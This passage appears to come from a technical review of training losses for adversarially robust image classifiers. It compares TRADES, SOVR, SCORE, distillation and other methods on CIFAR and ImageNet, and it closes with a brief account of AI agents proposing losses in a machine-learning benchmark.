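If cross-entropy already leads to the largest robust margin, there is less reason to replace it with a loss designed to enlarge margins. In the linear two-class case, if the two logits start at zero, they remain opposite, $z$ for the true class and $-z$ for the other. OVR is then $2\log(1 + e^{-z})$ and cross-entropy is $\log(1 + e^{-2z})$. Both are logistic losses that differ only in scale. The theorem of Feng and Paudice allows any constant step size, so both losses lead to the same weight direction and therefore the same decision boundary, even though OVR eventually doubles the logit margin.

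The argument does not transfer directly to deep networks, because several of its assumptions fail:

- **Separable data.** The theorem needs a model that withstands every attack on the training set. Even large networks don't achieve this on CIFAR-10.
- **Unlimited training.** In practice, researchers stop training early and use weight decay. Two losses with the same limit can give different networks at that point.
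- **An exact attack.** PGD only approximates the worst perturbation of a deep network.
- **A constant slope.** A deep network's slope varies from image to image, and the loss can influence it.

Feng and Paudice also trained deep networks, but they measured the curvature of the loss rather than the margins, and they used squared error instead of cross-entropy. Even in the linear case, the theorem concerns margins on the training points, and SOVR's experiments showed that wider margins there need not carry over to test images.

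## The cost in clean accuracy and the losses designed to reduce it

Robust training usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training (AT) lowered it by about eight percentage points. Some later losses were designed to recover part of this drop, while others increase robustness but lower clean accuracy further. Losses therefore have to be compared on both unperturbed and adversarial images.

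### A feature that predicts well and breaks easily

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains the cost with a constructed dataset. In a similar example, images of cats and dogs contain two kinds of evidence about their class. The shape of the ears indicates the correct class in 85% of images, and small perturbations cannot change it. Each of the 3,072 pixel values is also weakly related to the class, with a mean of 0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single pixel value predicts the class correctly only 51% of the time, but if the pixels vary independently, the sign of their average is correct 95% of the time. The best classifier for clean images uses both the ears and the pixels and is about 97% accurate.

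An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.06 towards the other class changes their average from 0.03 to −0.03, which reduces the combined classifier's accuracy to 11%. A classifier that uses only the ears is 85% accurate with or without the attack. Compared with the combined classifier, it gains 74 points of robust accuracy and loses 12 points of clean accuracy. No training loss can avoid this trade-off, because the pixels that help classify clean images become misleading under attack.

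Clean accuracy can also fall because the training set is small. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* analyses linear regression problems in which a single predictor is both accurate and robust. Even in these problems, adding perturbed copies of the training examples can increase the clean error if there is too little data. More data can prevent this drop in accuracy, but not the drop in the example with cats and dogs.

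### Clean error and boundary error

Zhang and colleagues based TRADES on a simple identity. An attack that may also leave the image unchanged succeeds in two cases. Either the network already misclassifies the clean image, or it classifies the image correctly but some allowed perturbation changes the prediction. The two cases can't overlap, so

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}} = R_{\mathrm{nat}} + R_{\mathrm{bdy}}.$$

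Here $R_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is the robust error, $R_{\mathrm{nat}}$ is the clean error, and $R_{\mathrm{bdy}}$ is the boundary error, which is the share of images that are classified correctly but lie too close to the decision boundary. In the example, the combined classifier has a clean error of 3% and a boundary error of 86%, while the classifier that uses only the ears has a clean error of 15% and a boundary error of 0%.

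To turn the identity into something a network can minimise, Zhang and colleagues bound each part with a surrogate loss $\phi$. For two classes and a score $f$ whose sign is the prediction, their bound is

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\mathrm{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{x'} \phi\big(f(x')f(x)/\lambda\big).$$

The stars mark the lowest achievable values, $R_\phi$ is the expected surrogate loss on clean images, and $\psi$ is an increasing function that depends on $\phi$. The first term on the right covers the clean error, and the second covers the boundary error. When a perturbed image $x'$ is on the other side of the boundary from $x$, the product $f(x')f(x)$ is negative and $\phi$ is at least 1, so the expected worst-case value of $\phi$ is at least as large as the boundary error. The bound is loose partly because the second term also counts unstable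 predictions on images that the network already gets wrong.

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight $\beta$ in the multiclass loss on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and tested the networks with 20 steps of PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 raises robust accuracy by 3.5 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.8. Raising it from 3 to 5 adds only about one point of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1. On a WideResNet, going from 1 to 6 reduced clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised accuracy under PGD from 49.1% to 56.6%. These figures predate AutoAttack, which later reduced the 56.6% to 53.1%, but the trend is probably sound because all the networks in the table use the same loss with different weights.

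The same identity applies to the CIFAR-10 results of Kanai and colleagues, where clean accuracy minus accuracy under AutoAttack is a lower bound on the boundary error.

| Loss and data | Clean error (%) | Boundary error (%) | Robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT, WRN-34-10 | 14.4 | 33.7 | 48.1 |
| SOVR, WRN-34-10 | 15.0 | 31.9 | 46.9 |
| TRADES, WRN-34-10 | 15.8 | 31.3 | 47.1 |
| TSOVR, WRN-34-10 | 16.9 | 29.8 | 46.7 |
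| AT with synthetic images, WRN-28-10 | 11.5 | 29.2 | 40.7 |
| SOVR with synthetic images, WRN-28-10 | 11.9 | 27.2 | 39.1 |

In the first four rows, each row has less boundary error and more clean error than the one above it. TSOVR has 3.9 points less boundary error than AT but 2.5 points more clean error. A million synthetic images reduce both kinds of error, even with a slightly smaller network. This fits the view that part of the drop in clean accuracy comes from having too little data.

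### Adding the two accuracies

Kanai and colleagues defend SOVR's trade-off by adding its clean accuracy to its accuracy under AutoAttack. They say that SOVR has the largest sum in almost all settings. These are the sums for their main results, with EWAT and MMA included because they change the ranking:

| Dataset and network | AT | SOVR | TRADES | TSOVR | EWAT | MMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
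| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 129.6 | 131.3 | 131.3 | 131.2 | 131.0 | 122.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 137.5 | 138.1 | 137.1 | 136.4 | 137.6 | 130.9 |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | 135.4 | 138.5 | 138.1 | 138.4 | 137.8 | 134.9 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 76.7 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 76.2 | 77.7 | 79.0 |

SOVR has a clear lead only on the wide network. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, it ties with TRADES and is 0.1 points ahead of TSOVR. Its lead on SVHN is smaller than the variation in clean accuracy between runs. On CIFAR-100, four of the other five methods have larger sums. With adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), SOVR's sum is 142.9 and AT's is 142.8.

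The CIFAR-100 row also shows that the measure is flawed, because high clean accuracy can make up for low robustness. MMA ranks first with a sum of 79.0, although it was designed to improve robustness and is 5.3 points less robust than AT.

In terms of the two errors, the sum is $200 - 2R_{\mathrm{nat}} - R_{\mathrm{bdy}}$, with errors in per cent. A clean error therefore counts twice and a boundary error once. Half the sum is the accuracy we'd expect if an attacker perturbed exactly half of all inputs, and there is no particular reason to assume that share. For a general share $q$ of attacked inputs, the expected accuracy is

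$$(1-q)\,A_{\mathrm{clean}} + q\,A_{\mathrm{rob}}.$$

Among AT, SOVR, TRADES and TSOVR on the wide network, AT is best when $q$ is below one third, SOVR between one third and about 0.9, and TSOVR above that. Someone sorting holiday photographs could therefore reasonably choose a different loss from someone filtering malicious uploads.

The sum of clean and robust accuracy can also hide large differences between versions of the same method. The AT baseline in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* has 85.0% clean accuracy and 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Its sum of 129.3 is almost the same as that of Kanai and colleagues' AT baseline, whose robust accuracy is 3.7 points higher. On CIFAR-100, the first paper's AT baseline has a sum of 80.5, larger than any in the table above, but a robust accuracy of only 21.3%. The two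 groups used different training schedules, so the higher sum isn't evidence of a better loss.

### Comparing whole curves

Each entry in such a comparison is one point on a curve of robust accuracy against clean accuracy. Varying $\beta$ in TRADES changes the balance between the two. The same can be done for AT by varying the training budget $\varepsilon$, since a smaller budget usually preserves more clean accuracy, and for SOVR by varying $M$ and $\lambda$. A new loss is better than an old one over some range if it gives higher robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy there, so that its curve lies above the old one. Comparing only one network per loss may not distinguish a better curve from a different point on the old curve.

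The CIFAR-10 results for the smaller network illustrate the problem. From TRADES to SOVR to TSOVR, clean accuracy falls by about half a point at each step and robust accuracy rises by about as much. These could easily be three points on the same trade-off curve. AT has lower clean and robust accuracy than SOVR, so SOVR improves on AT, at least at the settings tested.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues add to the doubt about whether TSOVR helps TRADES more than a larger $\beta$ would. Raising $\beta$ from 3 to 5 gained slightly more robustness per point of clean accuracy lost than TSOVR does on the wide network, though the attacks and networks differ.

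The sum of clean and robust accuracy can't replace the curve, because it weights them equally even though the rate at which one is traded for the other changes along the curve. In the table of $\beta$ values above, the sum rises from about 117.8 at $\beta = 0.1$ to 133.5 at $\beta = 3$, then falls to 132.4 at $\beta = 5$. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 3 adds 1.8 points with the same loss function, slightly more than SOVR's lead over AT on the smaller network.

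A fair comparison would train several networks per loss, choose their settings on separate validation images and test every network with AutoAttack. It would also repeat each run, because the differences are often less than one percentage point. This takes much more computation than producing a single table of results, which probably explains why few papers do it.

### Squared error and SCORE

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue that the usual definition of robust error creates part of the trade-off. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, they start from images whose labels are uncertain. If $q(x)$ is the true distribution of labels for an image and $p(x)$ is the network's output, the usual robust objective is

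$$\mathbb{E} \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x) \parallel p(x')\big).$$

The robust error requires the network to output the label distribution of $x$ at every nearby point $x'$. Suppose an image is a cat with probability 0.9 and a nearby image is a cat with probability 0.7. The first image requires an output of 0.9 at both points, and the second requires 0.7 at both. No network can do both, so even a perfect model of the labels has a positive robust error. Pang and colleagues say this requirement pushes the network towards an output that is too smooth.

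Their self-consistent robust error (SCORE) compares the output at $x'$ with the true distribution at the same point:

$$\mathbb{E} \max_{x'} D\big(q(x'),\, p(x')\big).$$

A network that matches the true distribution everywhere now has zero error, clean and robust. The trouble is that nobody knows $q(x')$ for perturbed images. If $D$ is a proper distance, however, the triangle inequality gives

$$D\big(q(x'), p(x')\big) \;\le\; D\big(q(x), p(x')\big) + D\big(q(x), q(x')\big).$$

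The last term doesn't depend on the network, so training can minimise the first term on the right, which needs only the label of the original image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, while the Euclidean distance does. In practice, Pang and colleagues use its square. With $e_y$ for the one-hot vector of the true class, the squared-error version of TRADES is

$$\lVert p(x) - e_y \rVert_2^2 + \beta \max_{x'} \lVert p(x) - p(x') \rVert_2^2.$$

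Squared error also changes which images have the most influence on training. With two classes and a probability $p$ for the true one, the gradient with respect to the logit margin has magnitude $1 - p$ for cross-entropy and $4p(1-p)^2$ for squared error. The two are equal at $p = 0.5$, but squared error has the smaller gradient both at $p = 0.05$ (0.18 compared with 0.95) and at $p = 0.95$ (0.01 compared with 0.05). Squared error therefore gives very little weight to the images that the network gets most badly wrong, whereas GAIRAT and MAIL give them more weight.

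Once a margin is large, its growth slows more under squared error than under cross-entropy. If the logits could move freely, as in the simple problem that Kanai and colleagues analysed, the margin would in the long run grow half as fast with squared error as with cross-entropy, and twice as fast with OVR as with cross-entropy.

SCORE's results on RobustBench are close to those of earlier methods. Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) also used a million synthetic images, so their networks are the natural comparison. On WRN-28-10, SCORE reached 61.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 88.6% clean accuracy, compared with their 60.7% and 87.3%. On the much larger WRN-70-16, it reached 63.4% and 89.0%, compared with their 64.2% and 88.5%. SCORE's clean accuracy was higher on both networks, but its robust accuracy was higher only on WRN-28-10, and the training recipes differ in more than the loss.

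SOVR reached 60.9% robust and 88.1% clean accuracy on WRN-28-10 with the same kind of synthetic images. SCORE's results are almost the same, although its loss has the opposite long-run effect on logit margins, so larger margins don't seem to be necessary for this level of robustness.

The theory behind SCORE may matter little at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. The true label of most photographs hardly changes at that size, so $q(x)$ and $q(x')$ should be nearly equal. But Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that some perturbed images no longer showed their original class. They showed people images that had fooled their best network and estimated that human accuracy under such attacks would level off near 90%.

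### Taking the Kullback–Leibler divergence apart

Cui and colleagues (2023) keep the divergence in TRADES but change how its gradient reaches the network. In *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, they show that the divergence has the same gradients as the sum of two simpler losses. Let $z$ and $p$ be the logits and probabilities for the clean image, and $z'$ and $p'$ those for the perturbed one. The two losses are

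$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j,k} p_j p_k \big[(z_j - z_k) - (z'_j - z'_k)\big]^2 \;-\; \sum_k p_k \log p'_k.$$

The first part is a weighted squared error between the logit differences of the two images. Training treats $z'$ and the weights $p_j p_k$ as constants in this part, so its gradient reaches only the clean logits and moves the clean output towards the perturbed one. The second part is cross-entropy with the clean output as a soft target, and it changes only the perturbed logits, moving the perturbed output towards the clean one.

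This form shows that the squared error has almost no effect when the network is very confident. For an earlier example image, with probabilities of 0.705 for cat, 0.259 for dog and 0.035 for truck, the largest weight on a pair of different classes is about 0.18. If the network gave cat 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, the largest weight would be 0.0098. The weights also come from a single prediction, which may be wrong.

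Cui and colleagues apply the gradient of the squared error to the perturbed logits as well as the clean ones. They replace $p_j p_k$ with weights averaged over images of the same class, so the squared-error term no longer vanishes when the model is very confident about an image. They also scale the two terms separately.

On CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10 and synthetic images, their network reached 67.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 92.2% clean accuracy. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reported 67.3% and 92.4% for a TRADES network of the same size. On CIFAR-100, the new loss did better on both measures, with 39.2% robust and 73.9% clean accuracy compared with 38.8% and 72.6% for TRADES. The gain of 0.4 points in robust accuracy on each dataset is small for a comparison of one network per method. But the gain in both accuracies on CIFAR-100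 is better evidence for the new loss than a gain in robustness alone, since changing $\beta$ would normally raise one and lower the other.

*Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2025), also by Cui and colleagues, adds a smoother function for the weights, mainly to help training converge on classes to which the soft target gives a high probability. They apply the loss to knowledge distillation as well as adversarial training.

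### Soft targets from a teacher

With one-hot labels, cross-entropy has no minimum at any finite margin. Soft targets change this. If the target distribution is $q$, the gradient with respect to each logit is $p_k - q_k$, which is zero when the output equals the target. With 0.7 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for truck, the best logit margin is

$$\log(0.7/0.25) = 1.03.$$

A soft target sets a finite best margin, and if the margin grows beyond it, the gradient pushes it back. The simplest soft target is label smoothing, which gives a fixed probability to the true class and divides the rest equally among the others. With ten classes and 0.9 for the true one, the best margin is $\log 81 = 4.39$ for every image. A teacher network can instead set a different target for each image, with a large margin where the class is clear and a small one where it is ambiguous. Squared error with one-hot labels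 has no finite optimum.

Goldblum and colleagues introduced this idea to adversarial training as adversarially robust distillation (ARD). A smaller student network learns from a robust teacher by minimising

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) + \alpha\tau^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(t_\tau(x) \parallel p_\tau(x')\big).$$

Here $t$ is the teacher's output on the clean image, $p$ is the student's output and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms. The temperature $\tau$ divides the logits before the softmax, so a larger value makes the targets softer. The first term still uses the one-hot label, so the output that minimizes the combined loss isn't exactly the teacher's.

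Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, prove that training on the divergence term alone, at a temperature of 1, is equivalent to adversarial training with soft labels. (They are not the Melis and colleagues who measured the parts of AutoAttack.) The divergence and the soft-label cross-entropy differ only by the entropy of the teacher's output, which doesn't depend on the student, so both give the same update for a fixed perturbed image.

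The method of Melis and colleagues combines this term, which copies the teacher's logits, with an upper bound on the worst possible loss. They compute the bound by passing the full range of allowed pixel values through the network layer by layer. The combination is meant to produce networks whose robustness a verifier can prove. Copying the teacher's logits raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points compared with copying its internal features. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so these results are not comparable with accuracies under AutoAttack.

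*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi et al., 2021) trains a student for empirical robustness without any one-hot labels. The student is trained to match the teacher's output on the clean image, for both the clean and the perturbed input. The attack also uses the teacher's output instead of the label. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, this student had 51.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.4% clean accuracy, compared with 49.2% and 83.9% for ARD and 49.2% and 81.9% for TRADES.

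Both distillation methods therefore improved on TRADES in clean accuracy, and the one without hard labels also gained more than two points of robustness. However, the students learned from a larger robust network, which has to be trained first. The comparison shows that soft targets are useful when a good teacher is already available, but it doesn't separate the effect of finite margins from that of the extra information in the teacher's predictions.

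A network can also provide its own soft targets. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, earlier work found that hard labels often lead to robust overfitting and used self-distillation to soften them. Self-distillation needs no larger teacher, but the targets can contain the network's own mistakes.

### What the leading models train with

The results of Kanai and colleagues on CIFAR-10 allow a rough comparison between changing the loss and changing other parts of training. Every row starts from AT with cross-entropy and gives the change in percentage points:

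| Change | AutoAttack accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SOVR loss, on WRN-34-10 | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| WRN-34-10 instead of PreActResNet-18 | +3.9 | +4.0 |
| AWP, on WRN-34-10 | +3.1 | +2.2 |
| One million synthetic images, WRN-28-10 instead of WRN-34-10 | +7.4 | +2.9 |

The last two rows also include other changes to the training setup, so they somewhat overstate the effect of the named technique. Even so, the new loss gives the smallest gain in robustness and is the only change that reduces clean accuracy.

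Changes inside the network can also have a larger effect. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* adds a module that rescales the network's internal activations, and trains it with two extra loss terms. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the module raised AutoAttack accuracy from 44.3% to 47.3% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. The starting AutoAttack accuracy was low, however, and the improved network is still less robust than the plain AT baseline of Kanai and colleagues, which reached 48.0%.

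The strongest CIFAR-10 networks of recent years used familiar losses. Wang, Pang and colleagues kept TRADES but used synthetic images from a better generator. With one million of these images, WRN-28-10 reached 63.4% under AutoAttack. Twenty million images and much longer training raised this to 67.3%. The larger WRN-70-16, trained with 50 million images, reached 70.7% robust and 93.3% clean accuracy. Kanai and colleagues had measured 60.1% robust and 86.1% clean accuracy for TRADES on WRN-28-10 with an older set of one million images. Better data, more of it and longer training therefore added about seven points of robustness and six points of clean accuracy on a network of the same size.

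Bartoldson and colleagues also used TRADES. They fitted scaling laws to find the best way to divide computation between network size and data, then trained a WRN-94-16 that reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7% clean accuracy. They predict from these laws that robust accuracy will rise slowly with further scaling and plateau near 90%.

*MeanSparse* (2024) set the next record by changing a network after training, suppressing small variations of its activations around their average. It raised the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network under AutoAttack to 75.3% without a new training loss.

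On ImageNet, the usual perturbation budget is 4/255, so the figures are not comparable with those for CIFAR-10. *MeanSparse* raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a large Swin transformer from 59.6% to 62.1%. Liu and colleagues had trained that transformer with ordinary adversarial training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) also kept ordinary adversarial training and changed the architecture. Their best network, a large ConvNeXt with a modified input stage, had 57.7% robust and 77.0% clean accuracy.

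The success of these networks doesn't prove that TRADES and cross-entropy are the best losses, because training at this scale is expensive and researchers may prefer a loss they already know how to tune. With a million synthetic images, SOVR still improved on AT by 1.6 points and on TRADES by 0.8. It is unclear whether gains of this size would remain with 50 million better images, but the gain of 0.4 points from the decoupled divergence suggests that they might shrink.

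### Losses designed by AI agents

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could design better machine learning methods. One of its 140 tasks was adversarial training. The agents could change the attack and the training loss, but not the data, network, optimiser or evaluation. They had the code for five baselines, including AT, TRADES, MART and TRADES combined with AWP, and had to work with several networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

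Qwen 3.6 Plus, a language model from Alibaba, produced the best loss of the five agents on both CIFAR datasets and the worst on MNIST:

$$\mathrm{CE}(z(x), y) + w\,\mathrm{CE}(z(x'), y) + 6w\,\mathrm{KL}, \qquad w = 1 - p_y(x').$$

The divergence is between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. The loss closely resembles TRADES and MART, with more weight on images that the network currently gets wrong under attack. If the true class has a probability of 0.95 on a perturbed image, the last two terms keep only a twentieth of their weight. GAIRAT and MAIL used similarly unequal weights and failed under AutoAttack, but this loss may be less fragile because the cross-entropy on clean images keeps its full weight.

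GPT-5.4, from OpenAI, was the only agent to use the logit margin explicitly. Its attack both increased cross-entropy and reduced the margin. Its training loss used targets between the one-hot label and the network's clean output, and gave more weight to images with low confidence or small margins. The expert reviewers called the method the most distinctive of the five, though its main components all appear in earlier losses.

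Across the group of eight tasks that includes this one, the best human methods averaged 45.6 and the agents' final submissions averaged between 26.2 and 39.4, with GPT-5.4 the highest of the agents. These averages are weak evidence about the quality of the training losses because the other tasks cover subjects such as privacy and attacks. Each agent also had at most three test runs, and newer models have since replaced those that Lyu and colleagues used.
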